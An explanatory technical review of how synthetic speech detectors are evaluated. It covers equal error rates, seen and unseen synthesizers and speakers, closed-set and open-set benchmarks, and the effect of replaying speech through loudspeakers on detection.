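# Closed-set and open-set testing of synthetic speech detectors: what seen and unseen synthesizers and speakers measure

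## What a detector test measures, and what "seen" and "unseen" mean

A synthetic speech detector is a program that estimates whether a recording of speech came from a person or a machine. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the results paper of the latest round in a series of public detection challenges, lists call centers, telephone fraud, forensics and social media disinformation among the areas where detectors could be used. Published error rates for detectors run from a few hundredths of a percent to more than 80%; guessing would give 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, particularly whether the synthesizers and speakers in a test also appeared in the detector's training data.

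### Synthesizers, detectors and scores

Synthetic speech comes mainly from two kinds of system. Text-to-speech (TTS) turns text into speech. Voice conversion (VC) takes a recording of one person and returns the same words in another person's voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) reports that the techniques behind them have converged so far that some systems now do both.

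Older TTS systems offer a small, fixed set of voices, usually made by recording professional actors. Many newer systems can imitate new speakers. In zero-shot cloning, the user supplies a short sample of the target's speech, often about three seconds, and the synthesizer copies the voice without further training on that speaker. This helps test designers, who can generate the same person's voice with several synthesizers.

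To build a detector, researchers collect real and synthetic speech clips and label each one. Papers often call real speech "bona fide", synthetic speech "spoofed" and a synthesizer an "attack", terms that come from work on protecting systems that check a speaker's identity by voice. Current detectors, in King's description, all consist of a feature extractor and a classifier. The extractor reduces the sound to numbers, which are either hand-designed measurements of the spectrum or the internal values of a large pretrained speech model, a network already trained on large amounts of mostly real speech. Training then adjusts the classifier until its output separates the clips labeled real from those labeled synthetic. The classifier is given no description of synthetic speech, so it can use any difference between the two sets, and if the synthetic clips came from five synthesizers, that difference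 may be peculiar to those five. King thinks the central problem is that training on known fakes makes a detector too specific to the methods that made them.

*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) separates a detector's scoring function, which gives each clip a score, from its decision rule, which labels the clip real if the score exceeds a threshold. In ASVspoof 5, a higher score means the clip is more likely to be real. Some other papers score for "fake" instead, which only reverses the inequalities.

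### The equal error rate on ten clips

A detector with a fixed threshold can make two kinds of error. *HISPASpoof* (Risques, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Spanish-language dataset, gives the usual definitions. The false acceptance rate is the share of synthetic clips classified as real, and the false rejection rate is the share of real clips classified as synthetic. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

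Here are ten invented clips, five real and five synthetic, in order of score:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | real | real | real | synthetic | real | synthetic | real | synthetic | synthetic | synthetic |

At a threshold of 0.75, the detector accepts no synthetic clips but rejects the real clips that scored 0.60 and 0.35, so the false acceptance rate is zero and the false rejection rate is 40%. At 0.32, it accepts all five real clips but also the synthetic clips that scored 0.70 and 0.40, so false acceptance is 40% and false rejection is zero. At 0.50, it rejects one of the five real clips and accepts one of the five synthetic clips, so both rates equal 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER).

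In a finite test, the two error rates may never be equal. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) takes the threshold where the rates are closest and averages them. If the easy synthetic clip at 0.05 is removed from the example, the rates at 0.50 become 20% and 25%, for an EER of 22.5%, even though the scores of the remaining clips haven't changed.

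An EER therefore describes how a detector performs on a particular test set, and it depends on the real speech in that set as much as on the synthetic speech. Kwok and colleagues paired 164 synthesizers with nine kinds of real speech. For one detector, the EER averaged over the synthesizers was about 1% when the real clips were news sentences from the VCTK corpus, and about 22% when they were interviews from another collection. They also point out that in a pooled test, synthesizers with more clips have more influence on the threshold. The tester finds the EER threshold afterwards using the correct labels, which nobody screening live calls has.

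### Why an EER can exceed 50%

If the scores were random, any threshold that rejected half the real clips would also accept about half the synthetic ones, so a 50% error rate is chance. Error rates above 50% are still meaningful.

Swapping the labels on the ten clips without changing their scores raises the EER to 80%, because at a threshold of 0.50 the detector now rejects four of the five real clips and accepts four of the five synthetic ones. The typical synthetic clip therefore ranks as more real than the typical real clip. The scores still distinguish the two kinds of speech, but in the wrong direction, so reversing their order brings the EER back to 20%.

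Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures the ranking directly. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "spoof" score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. In the original ten clips, the detector rates the real clip as more likely to be real in 22 of the 25 real–synthetic pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. After the swap, it is 0.12.

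*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports how a small neural network scored clips from eight synthesizers in the ASVspoof 5 development data, on a scale where 1 means real. Real clips averaged 0.627, while clips from the synthesizer labeled A12 averaged 0.945. The EER for A12 was 81.31%, or 18.69% with the scores inverted. A12 may have scored high partly because it is a unit-selection system, an older type that joins stored pieces of recorded human speech. The same detector was near chance on A13, with an EER of 53.00%.

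Flipping the scores would raise the EER on A14 from 5.65% to 94.35%, so it would not solve the problem. Someone with an unlabeled recording does not know which synthesizer made it, if any did, and so cannot know whether to flip its score.

### Four combinations of synthesizer and speaker

A synthesizer or a speaker is "seen" if it occurs in the data that trained a particular detector, and "unseen" if it does not. Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, a benchmark built around this distinction, cross the two properties to get four test conditions. Each suits a different question:

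| | Speaker seen | Speaker unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer seen | Can the detector classify new recordings from the machines and voices it was trained on? | Does what it learned about a known machine carry over to other voices? |
| Synthesizer unseen | Does detection carry over to a new machine when the voices are familiar? | Does detection hold up when the machine and the voice are both new? |

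The internal checks in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) belong in the upper right cell. They leave out one speaker at a time, while the synthetic training clips all come from the same five generator variants. The results therefore don't measure how well a detector would recognize clips from a sixth generator.

*AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark of emotional speech, belongs in the lower right cell because its training, development and test parts share neither speakers nor synthesizers. The training part has five synthesizers and four speakers, and the test part has eight other speakers. The test part also adds voice conversion and spontaneous emotional speech from podcasts, whereas the emotion in the training part was acted. This makes the test harder and probably more realistic, but a high error rate on it has at least four possible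 causes. In general, a result from the lower right cell must be compared with results from the other cells to show whether new synthesizers or new speakers caused the errors.

Most tests fall in the upper left cell unless someone plans otherwise. Suppose a researcher shuffles all the clips in a collection and puts a fifth of them in the test set. A speaker with ten clips is unseen only if all ten land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. A synthesizer typically contributes hundreds or thousands of clips, so it is even less likely to be unseen. A random split of clips therefore fills only the upper left cell, with new recordings from seen synthesizers and speakers.

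A current example is *SWIFT* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a detector designed for low-power hardware, with EERs between 0.03% and 1.81% on eight benchmarks. (The results for the WaveFake dataset are inconsistent. The paper lists an AUC of 0.9235 beside an EER of 1.54%, but by its own consistency check the AUC can never be lower than one minus the EER.) The paper describes the evaluation as "leakage-controlled" because all the short overlapping frames of a clip stay on the same side of the split, and real and fake clips go through identical preprocessing. Neither precaution keeps a synthesizer out of training, and the paper acknowledges that the results "measure seen-generator detection". Hong and colleagues argue more generally that random splits of a growing pool of synthesizers systematically overestimate robustness.

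### Seen by which detector?

Whether a recording counts as "unseen" depends on what the detector was trained on. The official division of ASVspoof 5 puts synthesizers A01 to A08 in training, A09 to A16 in development and A17 to A32 in evaluation, with different speakers in each part. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, a study of gender bias, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) wanted to control the mix of male and female voices, so they pooled the recordings and divided them again, 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, with all 32 synthesizers in every part and no guarantee that the speakers differ. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the same A17 clip that is an open-set item for an official challenge entry can, under their division, be used to test a detector trained on A17.

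*Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does something similar with the older ASVspoof 2019 data. Its main experiments add the original evaluation set, with synthesizers A07 to A19, to the training data and test on the original development set, whose synthesizers, A01 to A06, are also in the training set. No audio file is in both training and test, but every synthesizer in the test is seen. Knowing only that a detector was tested on ASVspoof 2019 is therefore not enough to place its result in the table.

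Two labels can also refer to the same synthesizer. Risques and colleagues count 17 synthesizers behind the 19 labels of ASVspoof 2019, because two systems from the training part return in the evaluation part under new labels.

Pretrained speech models make the distinction between seen and unseen speakers even less clear. Wang and colleagues warn that LibriLight, a speech collection that developers use for pretraining, contains people who also appear in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. A detector built on a model pretrained on LibriLight may have learned from those people's voices even if its labeled training set contains no clips of them. It is hard to say whether this makes the test easier, but those speakers are unseen only in the last stage of training.

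### What "unseen speaker" can mean

A "new speaker" in a test can mean three things. It may be a real person whose genuine recordings are new to the detector, in which case the risk is false rejection, where the detector mistakes an unfamiliar voice, accent or microphone for a fake. It may be a person whose voice someone has cloned, in which case the synthetic clips are new and the risk is false acceptance. Or it may be a built-in voice from a TTS system that doesn't represent anyone in particular.

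Datasets combine real and cloned speakers in different ways. *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) covers 50 speakers of English from India, of whom seven have only real clips, six have only synthetic ones, and the rest have both. Its split puts all of a speaker's clips on the same side, so training and test speakers don't overlap, but a single error rate over the test speakers combines errors on unfamiliar real people with errors on unfamiliar clones. In a preliminary experiment, Hong and colleagues drew 100 people from one collection of real speech, using the genuine recordings of 50 as the real class and the other 50 only as targets for cloning. "Unseen speaker" in that experiment means only a new cloned voice, so the results are not evidence about false alarms on new real people.

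In one part of the main *TWINSHIFT* benchmark, the synthetic clips come from five built-in voices of a system called MeloTTS, while the real clips come from 24 other people. A detector could do well on familiar material of this kind by recognizing the five voices, without learning anything about synthesis. A built-in voice also normally belongs to one synthesizer, so a new synthesizer tends to have new voices, and the lower left cell of the table (new synthesizer, familiar voice) is almost impossible to fill. Zero-shot cloning avoids this, which is one reason Hong and colleagues chose two cloning systems for the preliminary experiment.

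Stock voices are useful for studying how much the choice of voice matters. For their large detection dataset, *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated the same material with five default voices from one synthesizer, OpenVoice V2.

In papers about synthesizers, "unseen speakers" means people absent from the synthesizer's training data, who may or may not be absent from a detector's. In voice conversion, every clip has two speakers, the one who spoke the words and the one whose voice is heard, and a test can hold out either.

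### Closed and open, in three senses

The terms "closed-set" and "open-set" usually describe what a test contains. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) includes one test of each kind. Its closed-set test draws on the same pool of speakers and the same six TTS systems as the training data. Its open-set test adds new speakers, five more systems and new conditions for replay, in which speech is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. A closed-set test like this belongs in the upper left cell of the table. An open-set test usually belongs in the lower right, and often includes other changes as well. *AUDETER* instead uses the term "open-world", meaning that the real speech may also come from sources unlike those in training.

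The "closed condition" and "open condition" in ASVspoof 5 are rules about what entrants could use to build a detector. In the closed condition, they could train only on the challenge's own training part. In the open condition, they could add outside data and pretrained models, provided that nothing overlapped with the speakers or utterances in the evaluation, which ruled out models pretrained on LibriLight. In both conditions, the official training part contained none of the evaluation synthesizers, so the closed condition was an open-set test despite its name.

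The third use comes from attribution, the task of naming the synthesizer that made a clip. In closed-set attribution, every clip comes from a synthesizer in the training data, and the program picks one from that list. Open-set attribution adds the answer "unknown". *HISPASpoof* divides the probability of the most likely synthesizer by that of the runner-up, names the most likely one if the ratio is high enough, and otherwise answers "unknown". Four methods reached between 99.11% and 100% accuracy on the closed task. With two unfamiliar synthesizers in the test, accuracy fell to between 43.05% and 78.32%, even though Risques and colleagues had set the cutoff on a sample that included clips from those two systems.

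One of the unfamiliar synthesizers was XTTS-v1, and a common mistake was to assign unknown clips to its successor, XTTS-v2, which was in the training data. Such mistakes are not detection failures, because the clips are still correctly identified as synthetic, but they would mislead an investigator who wanted to know which tool was used.

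## Controlled experiments that change the synthesizer and the speaker separately

To tell how much of a detector's error comes from new synthesizers and how much from new speakers, an experimenter has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Hong and colleagues did this in the small experiment that preceded their main benchmark, and their results cover all four combinations of seen and unseen synthesizers and speakers. In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) used only one synthesizer but changed the real speakers and the synthetic voices independently.

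### Two synthesizers and 100 speakers

Hong and colleagues drew 100 people from Emilia, a large multilingual speech collection, and split them into 50 seen and 50 held-out speakers. They made the synthetic clips with two zero-shot cloning systems, F5-TTS and HierSpeech++, which generate speech by quite different methods.

They trained four detectors (SE-Res2Net, RawNet2, AASIST and RawBMamba) on real speech and F5-TTS clips, and kept HierSpeech++ for testing. The EERs, averaged over the four detectors, were:

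| | Seen speakers | Held-out speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS (seen) | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++ (unseen) | 39.6% | 54.8% |

With seen speakers, switching from F5-TTS to HierSpeech++ raised the average error by 38.6 percentage points. That was about nine times the 4.2-point increase from switching to held-out speakers with the seen synthesizer.

The ratio depends on the starting condition. A conventional "main effect" averages each change over both conditions of the other factor, which gives 44.1 points for the synthesizer (the mean of 38.6 and 49.6) and 9.7 points for the speakers (the mean of 4.2 and 15.2). The synthesizer effect is still larger, but by a factor of about 4.5.

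All four detectors did badly on HierSpeech++ even when it imitated people from the training data, with EERs from 32.6% for RawNet2 to 47.2% for RawBMamba. The real clips in both seen-speaker tests came from the same 50 people. If they were also the same recordings, they got the same scores in both tests, because a trained detector scores each recording on its own. The whole increase in EER from F5-TTS to HierSpeech++ would then come from the detectors scoring HierSpeech++ clips as more real than F5-TTS clips.

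In that case, the 39.6% EER understates how often a detector would miss HierSpeech++ clips if its threshold had been chosen using F5-TTS. At the threshold that gave 1% errors on F5-TTS, the detector would still reject only about 1% of the real clips, but it would accept more than 39.6% of the HierSpeech++ clips. The EER is lower because it is measured at a higher threshold, where the detector also rejects 39.6% of the real clips.

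The effect of new speakers was less consistent. On F5-TTS clips, SE-Res2Net rose from 1.4% with seen speakers to 7.4% with held-out ones, while RawBMamba stayed at 0.6%. On HierSpeech++ clips, every detector did worse with held-out speakers, by 8.8 points (RawBMamba) to 19.8 points (AASIST).

### Eleven extra points

With both the synthesizer and the speakers new, the average EER was 54.8%, which is 11.0 points above the 43.8% (1.0 + 4.2 + 38.6) expected if the two effects simply added up. Held-out speakers raised the EER by 4.2 points with the seen synthesizer and by 15.2 points with the new one, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Hong and colleagues take it to mean that speaker identity matters most once the synthesizer has changed.

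That may be true, but the 11 points are weak evidence for it, because equal changes in EER do not represent equal changes in how well a detector separates real clips from synthetic ones. At an EER of 1%, the scores of the two groups barely overlap, so moving them slightly closer together pushes only a few clips past the threshold. At 40%, the scores largely overlap and many clips are near the threshold, so a move of the same size produces many more errors.

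Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, describe the same problem in psychology experiments. In their example of a 100-kilometer drive, the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes when the starting speed is 40 km/h but about 14 minutes when it is 60. In a two-by-two experiment, a change of scale can remove any interaction unless the effects cross over, meaning that a change which raises the result in one condition lowers it in another. The average EERs do not cross over, because new speakers raised the error with both synthesizers and the new synthesizer raised it with both groups of speakers.

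One alternative scale is the distance between the real and synthetic scores. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, give the conversion for scores that follow two bell curves of equal width:

EER = Φ(−d′/2)

Here d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an EER of 1.0%, the matching point on the curve is −2.33, which makes d′ about 4.65. A d′ of zero corresponds to 50%, and a negative d′ to an EER above 50%. The four averages convert as follows:

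| | d′, seen speakers | d′, held-out speakers | Loss from new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS (seen) | 4.65 | 3.25 | 1.40 |
| HierSpeech++ (unseen) | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.77 |

New speakers lowered d′ more with the seen synthesizer than with the new one, although they raised the EER more with the new one. If the separate losses in d′ simply added, d′ would be −0.87 when both the synthesizer and the speakers are new, equivalent to an EER of about 67%. The measured EER was lower, at 54.8%.

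The conversion is rough because it assumes that the scores follow bell curves, though Hong and colleagues do not report the distributions, and because the figures are averages over four detectors. SE-Res2Net on its own shows the same reversal, with losses of 1.50 and 0.93, but RawBMamba does not. Its EER on F5-TTS was identical for both groups of speakers. A zero difference stays zero on any scale, so RawBMamba's 8.8-point increase on HierSpeech++ is an interaction whichever scale is used.

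I would not put much weight on that tie, however.

Every EER in the experiment is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, as would be expected with 500 test clips per class. If that was the test size, an EER of 0.6% means three misclassified clips in each class, which is too few to show that the speakers made no difference.

The average of 54.8% is 4.8 points above 50%, and that excess reflects a weak preference in the wrong direction rather than a further loss of information. The average also combines RawNet2, at 46.6%, with three detectors between 56.0% and 58.8%. It seems safest to conclude that the detectors were poor on the new synthesizer with seen speakers and of no practical use on it with held-out speakers.

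### Whose real recordings?

It is unclear whose genuine speech Hong and colleagues used in the two held-out-speaker tests. They write that the 50 held-out people were "used only to synthesize", which would mean that the genuine clips in all four tests came from the seen group. But they also describe the "evaluation speakers" in the F5-TTS test as disjoint from those in training, which suggests that the genuine clips came from new people too. They note that every set contains 50 speakers per class, which fits either reading.

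If the real clips always came from the seen group, the 4.2 and 15.2 points measure only the effect of new cloned voices. If the real speakers changed too, they also include errors on real clips of unfamiliar people.

### Changing real and synthetic speakers independently

Huang and colleagues separated the effects of the synthesizer and the speaker. They were concerned that a detector could do well just by memorizing the few voices that some TTS systems offer.

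They used TorToiSe, a TTS system with multiple voices, and trained AASIST, one of the four detectors in the other experiment. The training set had 34,305 clips, with real speech from 100 people and synthetic speech in ten voices. For testing, they combined real speech from the same 100 people or from 100 new ones with synthetic speech in the same ten voices or in ten new ones. They trained the detector three times and reported the average EER and its spread:

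| | 100 seen real speakers | 100 new real speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seen synthetic voices | 0.06% ± 0.01 | 0.01% ± 0.01 |
| 10 new synthetic voices | 0.64% ± 0.06 | 0.43% ± 0.15 |

A fifth test, with half of each group seen and half new, gave 0.49% ± 0.05.

New synthetic voices raised the EER by 0.58 points when the real speakers were seen and by 0.42 points when they were new. New real speakers lowered it by 0.05 points when the synthetic voices were seen and by 0.21 points when they were new. These drops are too small to suggest that unfamiliar people are easier to recognize as real. The 0.05-point drop is the difference between about four wrongly rejected clips and one, and the 0.21-point drop is not much larger than the spread between training runs.

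The separate tests suggest that unfamiliar synthetic voices, rather than unfamiliar real people, caused the rise from 0.06% to 0.43%. If Huang and colleagues had changed both groups at once, they would have seen only the rise and could not have told which group caused it.

They attribute the 0.01% result to the detector having more synthetic training data per speaker, and perhaps memorizing voices to some extent. That could explain why error rates were so low in both tests with seen synthetic voices, but not why the new real speakers produced fewer errors than the seen ones, since the two tests appear to use the same synthetic clips. The new real speakers may just have been slightly easier to classify.

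AASIST classified more than 99% of clips correctly when all the synthetic voices were new, so memorizing ten voices cannot explain its accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector learned features specific to deepfakes. But the experiment used only one synthesizer, TorToiSe, so those features could equally be specific to TorToiSe or reflect some other difference between its output and the corpora that supplied the real speech. Elsewhere in the same paper, AASIST's error rates reach double digits on generator types missing from its training data.

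The contrast between real and synthetic speakers may also be partly due to the detector having trained on ten times as many real speakers as synthetic voices, which gave it more opportunity to learn how real speakers vary. The real recordings all came from the same few corpora, so a new speaker did not necessarily mean a new kind of microphone, room or speaking style. Kwok and colleagues found much larger differences between news sentences and interviews by changing the kind of real speech, which these trials were not designed to do.

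Ten new voices is also a small sample. If they contributed equal numbers of clips, one voice with about 6% of its clips accepted as real could account for the entire 0.64%. The fifth test is compatible with a few difficult voices causing most of the errors, because its EER stayed near the higher figures even though only half its synthetic voices were new. Error rates for individual voices would settle this, but the paper gives only the totals.

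### How far the two experiments agree

With the synthesizer unchanged, new speakers raised the average EER by only 4.2 percentage points in Hong and colleagues' experiment, and by about half a point in Huang and colleagues' when both the real and the synthetic speakers were new. But these increases multiplied the EER by about five and seven, respectively. On the d′ scale, the two losses are similar, at about 1.4 and 1.2, although the bell-curve assumption is especially doubtful at such low error rates. A detector can therefore remain accurate on new speakers and still make several times as many mistakes as on familiar ones.

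There is much less evidence about the effect of unseen speakers when the synthesizer is also new. Huang and colleagues did not include an unseen synthesizer in their speaker trials, which leaves only the HierSpeech++ results, from one split of 100 people with no reported repeat runs. The held-out people's voices may have been harder to classify for reasons unrelated to being new. In *AUDETER*, Wang and colleagues found that error rates varied among five voices from the same synthesizer, OpenVoice. Swapping the seen and held-out groups and retraining would help to separate unfamiliar voices from difficult ones.

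The large synthesizer effect also comes from a single pair of systems, tested in one direction. In their main benchmark, Hong and colleagues found that swapping the training and test collections could change the result substantially. The 38.6-point effect is good evidence that a new synthesizer can defeat a detector even when the voices are familiar, but it may not be typical of new synthesizers.

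Neither experiment on speakers included a detector with a pretrained speech model, though Huang and colleagues used one elsewhere in their paper. *SNAP* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports EERs of 0.5% and 5.5% on seen synthesizers and 24% to 30% on new ones for a detector based on the pretrained model WavLM. All the test speakers were new, so the results don't measure the effect of familiar voices.

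In *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training speakers from one to ten while keeping the number of clips constant. Their detector was based on another pretrained model, wav2vec 2.0, and the synthetic clips were real recordings passed through a vocoder, the component of a synthesizer that produces the final sound wave. On Japanese speech, the average EER fell from 3.52% with one training speaker to 1.34% with four, and was 1.36% with ten. The pattern was similar with a vocoder absent from training. A few training speakers may therefore be enough for such a detector to handle new voices, but without a test on the training speakers, we can't know how much error the new voices still added.

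## Benchmarks with a closed-set and an open-set test side by side

The experiments on TorToiSe, F5-TTS and HierSpeech++ needed specially made splits. Other researchers use a simpler design, in which they train a detector once and score it on two ready-made tests, one closed-set and one open-set. In *EchoFake*, which has both tests, most of the difference between the two error rates seems to come from something other than the new synthesizers.

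### How EchoFake divides its clips

The real speech in EchoFake comes from Common Voice, a large public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Zhang and colleagues cloned voices from Common Voice with eleven zero-shot TTS systems. They also replayed many of the real and synthetic clips through a loudspeaker, which gave four kinds of clip: real, replayed real, synthetic and replayed synthetic.

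The open-set test changes the synthesizers, the speakers and the replay conditions all at once:

| | Training, development and closed-set test | Open-set test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizers | XTTSv2, F5-TTS, SpeechT5, LLaSA-1B, OpenAudio-S1, StyleTTS2 | CosyVoice2, IndexTTS, MaskGCT, OpenVoice-V2, FireRedTTS-1 |
| Speakers | One shared pool | New speakers |
| Playback | MacBook Pro, iPad Mini | Studio monitor speakers, Xiaomi phone |
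| Recording | iPhone, Samsung phone | Xiaomi phone, wired earbuds |
| Room | Meeting room, small home room | Larger office |
| Distance | 15 or 50 cm | 30 cm |

Every clip goes through the same loudness adjustment and MP3 compression, so a detector cannot separate the classes by file format. Even in the closed-set test, detectors have probably been trained on little speech from each speaker. The dataset has 81,890 clips from 13,005 people, about six each, so a speaker in the shared pool may have only a few clips in the training set, or none.

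Zhang and colleagues trained three detectors on EchoFake. The EER was higher on the open-set test than on the closed-set test for all three, rising from 3.95% to 21.13% for RawNet2, from 0.46% to 14.88% for AASIST, and from 0.27% to 11.86% for a detector based on the pretrained model wav2vec 2.0.

### Which clips caused the errors

These EERs treat only plain real speech as real. Replayed real speech counts as spoofed, along with both kinds of synthetic speech. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy for each kind of clip, from which it is easy to work out how many "spoofs" of each kind the detectors accepted as real:

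| Detector and test | Plain synthetic accepted | Replayed synthetic accepted | Replayed real accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, closed | 11.60% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| RawNet2, open | 5.70% | 23.58% | 34.11% |
| AASIST, closed | 1.27% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| AASIST, open | 1.34% | 10.22% | 33.08% |
| wav2vec 2.0, closed | 0.60% | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| wav2vec 2.0, open | 0.34% | 2.87% | 32.36% |

In the open-set test, the wav2vec 2.0 detector rejected 99.66% of the plain synthetic clips, 97.13% of the replayed synthetic clips and 67.64% of the replayed real clips. With 6,400 clips of each kind, it accepted roughly 22 plain synthetic, 184 replayed synthetic and 2,071 replayed real clips. Replayed real clips therefore made up about 91% of the spoofs it missed, and plain synthetic clips from the unseen synthesizers made up about 1%.

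The other two detectors had more trouble with replayed synthetic speech, but replayed real speech still made up the largest share of their missed spoofs, about 74% for AASIST and 54% for RawNet2. In the closed-set test, all three detectors had rejected at least 99.8% of the replayed real clips. They had learned to recognize speech replayed through the equipment used in training, but were poor at recognizing replay with other loudspeakers, microphones and rooms.

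The new synthesizers may have made a difference that the accuracy figures don't show, because each figure depends on the threshold and each test has its own EER threshold. RawNet2 accepted 11.60% of plain synthetic clips in the closed-set test and only 5.70% in the open-set test, but this drop doesn't mean that unfamiliar synthesizers are easier to detect. The replayed real clips made the open-set threshold much stricter, so RawNet2 also rejected about 21% of plain real clips, compared with about 4% in the closed-set test.

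An EER computed only on plain real and plain synthetic clips would remove the effect of replay. Zhang and colleagues don't report one, but their error rates give a range for it. At the open-set threshold, the wav2vec 2.0 detector wrongly rejected 11.84% of plain real clips and wrongly accepted 0.34% of plain synthetic ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first rate and increase the second until they met, so this EER must lie between 0.34% and 11.84%. By the same reasoning, it lies between 0.27% and 0.60% in the closed-set test.

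So the rise on plain speech could be almost nothing or more than 11 points. Even an exact figure would combine the effects of new synthesizers and new speakers.

### Better replay detection and a smaller gap

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, used the same splits and the same labels, so their results are directly comparable with the original ones. They trained their own detector and four others:

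| Detector | Closed-set EER | Open-set EER |
|---|---|---|
| MMS-Linear | 0.13% | 8.09% |
| XLSR-AASIST | 0.47% | 8.17% |
| ReplayFactor | 0.53% | 3.05% |
| MMS-AASIST | 0.54% | 7.26% |
| WavLM-Nes2Net | 1.68% | 21.72% |

The closed-set scores help little in choosing among the first four. That test has 1,500 plain real clips, so an EER of 0.13% corresponds to about two wrongly rejected clips and 0.53% to about eight. MMS-Linear has the lowest closed-set error in the table, yet its open-set error is more than twice ReplayFactor's.

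ReplayFactor treats the origin of the speech and the presence of replay as separate properties. One branch of the network learns to distinguish human from synthetic speech, whether or not it has been replayed, and a second learns to distinguish replayed from plain speech, whether human or synthetic. The second branch also receives constant-Q cepstral coefficients, hand-designed measurements of the spectrum that earlier researchers had found useful for detecting replay. An additional training objective pulls together the internal representations of clips that share a property. In the origin branch, for example, plain and replayed human speech end up close together.

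The comparison with MMS-AASIST is the most informative because both systems use the same pretrained encoder and the same kind of classifier. The additions lowered the open-set EER from 7.26% to 3.05%. When He and colleagues removed the spectral measurements, the error rose to 8.11%, whereas removing the objective that groups similar clips lowered it slightly, to 2.70%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on better evidence of replay, as expected if replayed real speech caused most of the original errors.

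The encoder came from AntiDeepfake, a project that further trained pretrained speech models for deepfake detection. That training may have included speech from some of the five open-set synthesizers, so they may not all be unseen, even though they are absent from EchoFake's training set.

ReplayFake-CN, a Chinese dataset also made by He and colleagues, can separate the effect of new synthesizers from that of new replay equipment. It contains about 185,000 replayed synthetic clips from 22 TTS systems, recorded with 90 pairs of playback and recording devices. The detector ReplayFactor was less accurate with new devices than with new synthesizers. It identified 96.95% of the clips correctly when only the synthesizer was new, 83.00% when only the devices were new and 73.75% when both were.

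Those percentages differ from the usual detection rates because the detector had to choose among all four kinds of clip. Labeling a replayed fake as a plain fake may therefore count as an error, even though that label would still flag the clip as fake. The test also has no real clips, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The replayed fakes in training came from ReplayFake-CN, while the other three kinds came from the researchers' internal data, so the detector may have learned to recognize which dataset a clip came from as well as whether it was replayed.

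### Whether replayed real speech is real

A bank that verifies customers by voice has good reason to reject a recording of a customer, even though the voice is genuine. Zhang and colleagues mention criminals who replay snippets from earlier calls or social media. A journalist checking a phone video of a politician speaking over a public address system needs the detector to accept the clip as real. Both ways of labeling replayed real speech are defensible, but they produce different EERs for the same detector.

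Because EchoFake labels replayed real clips as spoofs, a detector that separates human from synthetic speech perfectly but ignores replay would have an EER of 25%. A third of the spoofs are replayed real clips, and the detector scores them just like the plain real ones. At a threshold that rejects a quarter of all human speech, it wrongly rejects 25% of the plain real clips and wrongly accepts 75% of the replayed real clips. Those accepted clips are 25% of all spoofs, so the two error rates are equal.

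A detector could be perfect under EchoFake's labels by giving high scores to plain real speech and low scores to everything else, without distinguishing among the low-scoring clips. If a tester relabels replayed real speech as real, and it makes up half of the real class, this detector's EER rises from zero to 33.3%. At the threshold that gives this EER, the detector rejects two thirds of the low-scoring clips, so it rejects a third of the real class and accepts a third of the synthetic clips.

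These labels also affect how detectors trained elsewhere score on EchoFake. Zhang and colleagues trained the same three kinds of detector on each of three older collections (ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and WaveFake) and tested them on EchoFake's open set. The nine EERs ranged from 37.81% to 56.23% and averaged 48%. An ordinary collection of real and synthetic speech would not teach a detector to reject a replayed human voice, so part of that error arises because EchoFake counts such replays as fake. But a perfect detector of synthetic speech would have had an EER of 25%, so the labels alone cannot explain results this close to chance.

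In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) built the ReplayDF dataset by playing and re-recording real and synthetic speech in six languages with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Each replayed clip keeps its original label, real or synthetic. The team also kept the original of every clip, so they could test detectors on the same sentences, voices and synthesizers before and after replay, with nothing else changed.

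Their best detector, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an EER of 4.7% on the originals and 18.2% on the replayed versions. At a fixed threshold, replay barely changed the share of real clips the detector accepted (98.3% before and 97.7% after), but the detection rate fell from 100% to 59.4% for XTTS v2 and from 82.6% to 40.7% for Bark.

Adding artificial noise to the original clips changed the accuracy for each synthesizer by at most about three points, and sometimes improved it. Müller and colleagues therefore think that replay removes traces of synthesis that the detector relies on, rather than just masking them with noise. They also retrained the detector on clips altered to imitate the acoustics of the ReplayDF setups. This lowered the EER on replayed speech to about 11%, so the problem persisted even when the training included the test acoustics.

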